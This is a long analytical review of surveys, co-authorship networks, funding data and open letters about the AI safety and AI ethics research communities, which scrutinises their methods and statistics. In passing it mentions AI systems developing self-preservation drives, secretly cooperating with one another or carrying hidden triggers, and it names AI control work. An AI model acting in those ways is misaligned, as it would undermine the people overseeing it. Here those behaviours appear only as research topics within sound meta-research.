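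The gap of 1.7 points between safety researchers and academics is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with seven people. The bigger problem is that most of the seven came from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study and where Field was a fellow at the time. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship are likely to be worried about AI already. A computer scientist who publishes on robustness, or an engineer on a company's safety team, might have answered differently.

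Field also describes two opposing worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and want more caution. But many people may hold a mixture of the two, because Field identified these worldviews using a low threshold of 0.25 for correlations between answers. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

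### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from alignment research. For instrumental convergence (the tendency to seek resources whatever the goal), 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For scalable oversight it was 58 per cent. (The paper's abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

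People who knew these concepts were more concerned. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated is 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Part of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. The seven safety researchers' ratings of the statement about turning AIs off add up to nine, so none of them can have agreed with it. About 20 to 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight. If the seven were among them, then between 21 and 23 per cent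 of the others in that group agreed with the statement, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to about 19.

The rest of the correlation may exist because people's views on AI affect how much they read about alignment. Those who fear AI have a reason to read about it, while those who find the subject fanciful will soon stop. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't show that studying astrology would persuade sceptics.

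Field's reading experiment could have separated cause from selection, because a computer assigned the readings at random. Each participant read one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about alignment
- an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison

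Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are hard to shift. But only 87 people gave second ratings, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Participants also read for only five minutes, which is very different from learning a field. Some clearly understood the argument and rejected it, including one who complained that the author had drawn conclusions "naively from a graph".

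A much larger survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has questioned authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them how likely advanced AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median was also 5 per cent among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans. If thinking about the subject usually made people more worried, their figure should have been lower. But a median can hide differences among the most worried respondents, and people who had thought about the subject may not have studied it.

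MATS could run a better test by surveying applicants before it selects them and again a year later, and comparing its fellows with the people on its waiting list.

### What AI researchers in general expect

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents answered in December 2024, so they had not seen the models released in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, gives the main figures in its article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

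The median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of human power was 10 per cent, twice the 2023 figure. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few change their minds. Here 51 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, so the median would have been lower if one respondent in fifty had said 5 instead of 10. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10 per cent in 2023.

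Respondents also expected faster progress than before. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

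### Who answers and who does not

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply. If worried researchers were much more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is. Critics have raised this objection for years, and AI Impacts has answered it in detail for the 2023 survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid people to take part, which attracts some who have no interest in the topic, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers cannot have made up much more than a tenth of the sample.

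AI Impacts also looked up people who had not replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These biases seem small and would shift the results in different directions. But there may be others that AI Impacts could not measure, and the response rate has since fallen by a third.

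However biased its sample is, the latest survey shows that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously. About 760 respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, nearly 4 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted would still hold that view. But the survey does not show that a typical AI researcher believes in a 10 per cent risk.

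Researchers at frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list, so the sample probably contains too few of them, as Portfolio notes. In interviews, company staff have tended to expect faster progress than academics do. Surveying more of them might therefore make the forecast dates earlier, though the effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess.

### Probabilities and worries

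O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction because they think it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024, this team at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs all came up more often.

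The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, which makes every share small. Existential risk is counted separately from alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI, disempowerment and general fears about safety. Together these categories come to at most 12 per cent, while all forms of misuse together come to nearly 25 per cent. Misuse still ranks higher, but the contrast is less stark.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts every questionnaire that someone started. The 4,260 questionnaires they analysed came from 4.3 per cent of the people they invited.

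The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in much the same order. In its latest survey, 83 per cent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

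Beliefs about the future of AI seem to explain some of the disagreement. Half of the respondents in London's survey thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of the rest, who were five times as likely to name hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's sample, too, academics and industry staff doubted existing methods more than safety researchers did. A person can therefore accept that a superhuman AI would be dangerous but worry more about something else because they do not expect anyone to build one soon.

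*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming results from a third kind of survey, a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if no one died. A severe cyberattack could meet that definition, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

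### Support for safety research and for slowing down

AI researchers agree much more about funding safety work than about the size of the danger. In a 2016 survey, 47 per cent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which surveyed 524 authors at leading conferences, found that 68 per cent did. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research. The questions differ somewhat, but most of the increase seems to have come before the release of ChatGPT.

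This support does not imply a fear of catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which are goals few engineers would object to. Their respondents reported only moderate familiarity with the field.

Specific safety measures have also had wide support, at least among specialists. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices for companies that aim to build AGI. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that these companies should assess the risks of a model before releasing it and submit to outside audits. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the result is not evidence of agreement in the wider field.

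Researchers are far more divided over whether to slow down. AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

Opinion may have shifted since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, about 55 per cent in total. But this poll and the earlier one asked different questions of different people, and the 103 respondents were volunteers rather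 than a random sample. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly ten points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost two-thirds of the respondents thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

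### Politics and moral views

Surveying the community directly avoids relying on the few safety researchers in a larger sample of AI researchers. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran such a survey in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) draws on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Berg later said that about 80 per cent of them had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year, so they are a better guide to working members than the seven in Field's sample.

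AE Studio also surveyed effective altruists and found them lukewarm about longtermism. According to a discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, this conclusion came mainly from responses to two statements, one expressing a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and the other saying that such causes should be its primary focus. The second is harder to agree with, because someone can spend a career on AI safety without wanting every other cause to come second. Still, the result makes it harder to treat longtermism as the shared value that Haas's definition requires, even for the core around effective altruism.

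The community's politics are difficult to compare with those of other AI researchers. The surveys that place effective altruists on the left or centre left leave out many safety researchers. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China and the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in 92 countries, and only 36 per cent worked in the United States or Britain, where most AI safety organizations are based. A fair comparison would ask the same questions of safety researchers and other AI researchers in the same country.

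Safety researchers scored on average a full point higher than academics and industry staff on whether some AIs may have a welfare we should care about. Field nevertheless reports that people in every group were about equally likely to think so. Safety researchers' longer-standing interest in the minds of future machines could explain the gap, but so could the choice of seven people from one fellowship.

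*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared the views of AI researchers and the public on whether developers should build AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale where positive numbers mean agreement, researchers averaged −0.70 for the view that developers should never build such systems, and the public averaged 0.20. Researchers were close to neutral on whether developers should actively try to build them (0.06), while the public leaned against it (−0.35). Both groups firmly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate the matter.

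Members of the safety community are unsure what their colleagues think. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to show compassion for all sentient beings, started polling core researchers and forum readers on disputed questions, as it explains in *What is the alignment community thinking*. In a later round, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, CaML said that people it had spoken to had very different intuitions about where the community stood. That round began with a panel of 15 "alignment researchers", including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Machine-learning engineers from company safety teams might have answered quite differently.

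## Publication and co-authorship networks

Unlike surveys, publication records don't depend on who chooses to respond, because every paper lists its authors. Two recent studies use published papers to measure how much AI safety researchers and the AI ethics community work separately, and whether they study the same topics.

### How a co-authorship network works

In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. Researchers usually measure homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, by the share of links that join two members of the same group.

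A hypothetical network has four safety researchers (Ana, Ben, Carl and Dee) and four ethics researchers (Eve, Finn, Gus and Hal). Ana, Ben and Carl write a paper together, which makes three links, and Carl writes another with Dee. Eve, Finn and Gus write one, and Gus writes another with Hal. Dee also writes one paper with Eve and one with Hal. Eight of the ten links are within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent.

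Eight people can form 28 pairs, and in 12 of those both people belong to the same group. If links were random, about 43 per cent would therefore fall within a group. The observed share is higher, so these researchers do prefer to work with members of their own group.

Dee matters more to this network than anyone else, because every chain of co-authors from safety to ethics passes through her. If she left, the seven remaining links would each connect two people in the same group, so homophily would rise to 100 per cent even though nobody else had changed their habits.

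### Safety and ethics authors at twelve conferences

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, applies this method to real papers. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three on ethics, fairness or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to check titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

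Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. A score of 1 means the paper is purely about safety, 0 means it is purely about ethics, and anything in between is mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, from all their papers, and built the network from the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

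Homophily in this network was 83.1 per cent. The paper does not give the level expected by chance, but its results for each group imply about 51 per cent. Safety and ethics researchers appear to avoid each other almost as much as the two groups in the invented example.

However, the comparison exaggerates the divide because it uses the same papers to label researchers and to link them. In the invented example, Dee has written one paper with a safety colleague and two with ethics colleagues, Eve and Hal. If the two papers with Eve and Hal used only ethics keywords, this method would place Dee closer to ethics than to safety. Her links to Eve and Hal would then count as links within a group, and homophily would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

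Co-authors would tend to be on the same side even if researchers had no preference. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, each author had three papers and was assigned to the side with the majority, and any two co-authors shared one paper. Co-authors would then be on the same side 62.5 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected if they shared none. If they shared two papers, the figure would be 75 per cent. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by assigning the authors' labels at random and by rewiring the links, but neither test allows for this effect. They could correct for it by shuffling the papers' labels and then scoring the authors again. The true gap is probably still large, but smaller than 83 against 51.

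Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one subject, which cannot be right. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them a mixed author, so two such people can never be linked. The links between the groups must come from mixed authors whom the study counted on one side or the other.

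Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. Fewer than one paper in ten matched both, so many of these people seem to have written about safety in one paper and ethics in another. Some may have matched both lists only because the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation". Even so, half the field's regular authors have some connection with both subjects, which makes it hard to describe the field as two closed camps.

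A second network, which links papers that share an author, shows a weaker division. Its homophily was 71.2 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent expected by chance. Someone who writes one paper of each kind connects the two literatures in this network but is assigned to only one side in the author network.

### The few authors who connect the groups

To see who holds the two groups together, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains. The best-connected 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results in the text are for authors.)

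Most co-authorship networks have a few prolific people in the middle, so those numbers are less alarming than they sound. When the researchers kept the network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, 86.4 per cent of the chains still went through the top 5 per cent. The division between safety and ethics therefore accounts for less than two percentage points of the concentration.

After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 most connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. But the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, so removing 100 could hardly leave any of them, and the share fell to zero with shuffled labels too. After 200 removals, the share carried by the top 5 per cent had fallen by 37 points in the real network, by 39 with shuffled labels and by 59 with rewired links, which contradicts their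 claim that the real network decays much faster than the random ones.

Homophily is better evidence that the groups depend on a few people. Removing the 200 most connected authors raised it from 83.1 to 89.7 per cent, and removing 400, or 9 per cent of all authors, raised it to 90.7 per cent. Links between the groups therefore fell from 16.9 to 9.3 per cent of the total. Senior researchers with many co-authors account for a disproportionate share of these links, and a few retirements or changes of interest could noticeably reduce mixing between the groups.

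Distances between authors also suggest a modest divide. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. The share was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors and 15 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected to each other than to safety researchers. They seem to form several small groups rather than one closed community, and some of these groups seem to know safety researchers better than they know each other.

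The study also does not compare its results with other pairs of subjects. People tend to write papers with colleagues in their own department or company, so researchers on computer vision and on speech recognition probably show high homophily too, even though the two groups are not in dispute. Measuring a few such pairs at the same conferences would show how much of the 83.1 per cent is ordinary specialization.

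### Problems that both fields study

Researchers can study the same problems without working together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for subjects shared by AI ethics and AI safety in about 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The earlier review found that the number of safety papers published each year had been growing since 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning.

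The researchers first compared the words in the titles and abstracts. Ethics papers contained far more terms related to racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and "recourse" (a person's ability to challenge an automated decision). Safety papers covered catastrophic risks, technical bugs, hidden triggers planted in models and inputs unlike the training data. One of the researchers then read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies from a long list.

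The most common risk in the ethics papers was discrimination, and in the safety papers it was a badly specified system, for instance one that its designers had fitted too closely to a particular set of data. Seven risks turned up regularly in both. The fields often approached them differently:

| Shared problem | Main concern in ethics papers | Main concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | People get no explanation they can act on | Developers cannot monitor or control the model |
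| Poorly understood systems | People and AI systems misunderstand each other in use | Designers misjudge what the system needs or can do |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Tests miss unfair outcomes | Tests misjudge capability, robustness or misuse |
| Weak governance | Nobody is liable for harm | Systems are not reliable throughout their life |
| Unknown training data | Data may be stolen, illegal or abusive | Data affect what a model memorizes and can do |
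| Changing data | A fair system becomes unfair | An accurate system becomes inaccurate |
| Malicious use | Attacks, and unethical commands to AI systems | Attacks that get past a model's safeguards |

The vocabulary of the two fields is also becoming more similar, mainly because the language of safety papers is moving towards that of ethics papers. This may reflect a change of interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could have the same effect by making all papers sound alike.

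The table is good evidence of common subjects, but these may not lead to common solutions. A method for finding the part of a model that produces deception may not help someone learn why a bank refused them a loan. One person did all the coding for this part of the study, and nobody checked it independently.

### The dispute over attention and money

Many ethics researchers object to talk of human extinction because money, talent and public attention are limited. They argue that resources devoted to a speculative catastrophe cannot help the people whom existing systems already harm, many of them from marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". It does not depend on Gebru and Torres's critique of the safety movement's origins.

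Safety researchers reply that the problems overlap, so an interpretability tool could reveal a racial bias as well as a hidden goal. They also argue that the larger danger gets less attention than it deserves. Extinction would kill the people whom ethics researchers want to protect along with everyone else, and for years very few people worked on preventing it. Some engineers add that ethics research is too hard to apply, because a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" gives them nothing specific to change in a model.

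The two replies are in tension. The more the problems overlap, the more ethics research already helps to prevent catastrophe, and the less neglected work to prevent catastrophe is. The claim that this work is neglected is strongest where the problems do not overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that almost only safety papers dealt with AI systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with one another. They also found that almost only ethics papers dealt with environmental inequality, the management of workers by algorithm and the collection of data without consent, so a safety researcher cannot answer a complaint about those three subjects by pointing to overlap.

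Publication counts offer a rough check on the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the conferences published almost equal numbers of purely safety and purely ethics papers, and the yearly total for both subjects rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Safety research has evidently not displaced ethics research in computer science. But the ethics literature might have grown faster without safety as a rival, and many of the safety papers have nothing to do with extinction. The claim also concerns the attention of ministers, journalists and donors, which publication counts don't measure. A better test would be whether a funder or newspaper that took up existential risk then gave less money or coverage to present harms.

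### Confrontation, disengagement, coexistence and bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the fields deal with each other, according to whether authors engage with the disagreement and whether they try to bring the two kinds of work together. A language model sorted the papers:

| Mode | What the authors do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | 32 |
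| Disengagement | Leave the disagreement alone | About 3,390 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge the other side but keep to a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out the differences and look for joint work | 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement, which makes up 95.4 per cent of the total, as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. Most of these authors probably made no such choice, since a paper on making image classifiers more robust, for example, has little reason to discuss those tensions. The high share is therefore weak evidence that the fields ignore each other.

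Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics conferences. This doesn't show that safety researchers are more polite, because the study left out blog posts, including those on the forums where safety researchers do much of their arguing. The numbers are also small enough for sorting errors to matter. If the language model had wrongly marked one in a hundred ordinary papers as confrontational, that alone would have produced about 34. A human check of 272 papers found reasonable agreement with the model, with scores of 0.68 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

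Papers that do engage with the other field rarely reject its concerns outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 instances in which one of these papers took a position on a risk or remedy. The paper endorsed it in 71 per cent of cases, accepted it with reservations in 26 per cent and contested it in just over 1 per cent. Forty-four per cent of confrontational papers and the same share of bridging papers discussed how to describe catastrophic risk and how much priority to give it, compared with only 21 per cent of coexistence papers. Critics and bridge-builders therefore seem to differ mainly in how they argue, rather than in their topics.

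Each of the four approaches has its uses. Confrontation can expose assumptions that polite colleagues don't question, but it can also drive away newcomers who don't want to join a feud. Coexistence avoids conflict but lets problems that belong to both fields go unstudied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging but admit it might sometimes weaken necessary criticism.

### Venues, labels and unpublished work

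The two studies use different rules to assign papers to fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count every paper at AIES and FAccT as ethics, while Roytburg and Miller classify papers by keyword. An AIES paper on mechanistic interpretability is therefore an ethics paper in the first study. In the second it is a safety paper, unless it also contains an ethics keyword.

These rules push the results in opposite directions. Sorting by venue can create an overlap, because a safety researcher who publishes at an ethics conference looks like an ethics researcher interested in safety. Sorting by keyword can separate people who study the same thing but describe it in different words. For example, "interpretability" is on the safety list and "data privacy" is on the ethics list, but someone who studies whether a model has memorized medical records may need both terms. Neither study surveyed researchers about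 which field they thought they belonged to, though emailing a few hundred of them would have been a useful check.

The choice of conferences also affects the co-authorship figures. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers, about a fifth. Both attract lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, who have fewer opportunities than engineers to write papers with machine-learning researchers. Some of the homophily may therefore arise because researchers work in different university departments. Repeating the calculation with papers from NeurIPS alone, where almost everyone has technical training, would remove much of this effect.

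Neither study covers work that companies never released. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and company reports, partly to avoid counting papers twice, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included papers from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The real divide is smaller than it looks if safety and ethics staff at these companies work together on internal tests, and larger if they rarely meet. The second seems more likely at companies with separate teams for the two subjects, but published papers cannot show whether this is so.

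### Whether money leads or follows

If separate funders created the two fields, joint grants might bring them together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some kinds of funding encourage confrontation, but they do not study the question. An informal dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026 offers some evidence on a related question, whether funding reaches a research area before or after researchers do. It records 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants, and compares the funding with yearly counts of preprints on each topic.

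Grants came before the work in some areas of AI safety and after it in others. In governance, yearly grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the publications. Grants also came first in AI control, which aims to keep untrustworthy models from doing damage. Redwood Research received $9.4 million in 2021, two years before it had a formal research programme on the subject. In evaluations, specialist organizations began testing models for dangerous capabilities in 2022 and 2023, but nearly all of the $96.7 million in recorded grants came in 2024 and 2025.

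Preprints on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The dataset records about $1 million in total grants for this work, which almost certainly understates its funding, because companies such as Anthropic pay for much of it through salaries and computing power that the dataset does not count as grants. The dataset also overstates funding for evaluations, since about two-thirds of that figure is for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union that also do other things.

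The preprint counts are rough too, since they come from keyword searches and a topic can exist for years before it has a settled name. The dataset is therefore enough to rule out the idea that research always follows funding, but not to show why any particular topic grew. It also covers only safety, and nobody seems to have compiled a matching record for AI ethics. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the two fields compete for the same donors.

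### Attempts to join the two communities

The most visible attempt to bring the communities together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024 with Stuart Russell as its president. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an international AI summit there. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind, as well as Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, known for their work on AI ethics and AI's social effects. The association ended the conference with a ten-point call to action, asking for binding safety standards and more public money for research.

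Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second conference, in 2026. They praised the association but pointed out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. At an event organized this way, each group can easily end up attending only its own sessions. They suggested joint tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together.

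Shared problems may do more than shared conferences to bring safety and ethics researchers together, because they give the two groups a reason to need each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the example of filtering toxic language. Methods that make a model less offensive have also made it treat marginalized groups worse, so a safeguard that passes one field's test can fail the other's. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. The two fields could also work together on a policy for releasing model weights, which has to address the concerns of both. Safety researchers worry that anyone could misuse a published model, and ethics researchers worry that a few companies will control the technology if nobody publishes one.

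If IASEAI is working, people who met at its conference should begin to write papers together, and links between the groups should depend less on a few senior authors. Later editions of the conference will make it possible to check this. Attendance figures would not be enough, since people who come to a conference on safe and ethical AI probably already wanted to talk to the other side.

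## Open letters and public statements as evidence

The list of signatories on an open letter records who was willing to support its demand publicly, and often gives their job titles. It is weaker evidence of what they believe, because a few people write the text and everyone else can only accept or refuse it. The list also leaves out people who agreed with the demand but never heard of the letter or were afraid to sign.

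Four letters published between 2023 and 2026 made very different demands:

| Letter | Date | Demand | Addressee | Signatories | Employers' endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI companies | More than 50,000, including professors and executives | None from the leading companies |
| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular | Hundreds of professors, executives and public figures | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed |
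| "Right to Warn" | June 2024 | Let staff speak about risks without retaliation | AI companies | 13 current and former company employees | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | Support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development | US government | 1,134 company employees at launch, 1,386 later | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Few company employees signed the pause letter, which asked their employers to stop work. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the early list. More than a thousand employees signed a 2026 appeal that asked only for preparations for a possible slowdown. Only 13 people signed "Right to Warn", which made requests of the signatories' own employers. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from DeepMind, according to Robins-Early in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. Six of the 13 withheld their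 names, The Hill reported.

Stronger demands can still attract many signatories from outside the companies. In 2025, a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence gained over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. A list of that size is evidence of public support, but weak evidence of what safety researchers want.

### Why people signed the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the pause letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that FLI staff consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Within days the list included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. People had also maliciously added false names after the letter was shared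 too early. FLI said it had improved its checks, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list, so those are more reliable than the total.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with a public email address and nearly all the early ones with ties to MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The group included retired academics, active AI researchers, law professors and company heads from five continents.

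Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it was unrealistic or the wrong step. They signed to give companies an excuse for caution, push governments to regulate or get the public to pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most of the group worried less about extinction than about present or near-term problems, including misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies.

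Some did agree with the letter as written. One thought a six-month cooling-off period would have improved the adoption of any technology in history. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools, considered it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

The study is coursework that had not been peer-reviewed, and signatories with doubts may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May 2023, a month after the letter appeared. By then the companies were clearly not going to pause, and signatories may have forgotten how hopeful they had been. Even so, the interviews show that signing the pause letter doesn't mean that someone fears extinction, let alone belongs to the AI safety community.

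### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The 2026 signatories, who were worried about automated AI research, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It had 1,324 when the programmer and blogger Willison wrote about it a few days later, and eventually 1,386.

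Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that 394 of the letter's signatories worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had just dismissed all three, and Wang says she coined the term "pacing", so they had reasons to emphasize the letter's support. But their number is plausible. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 330 names from OpenAI. If OpenAI's share stayed the same as the list grew, the final list would include about 400 of its employees.

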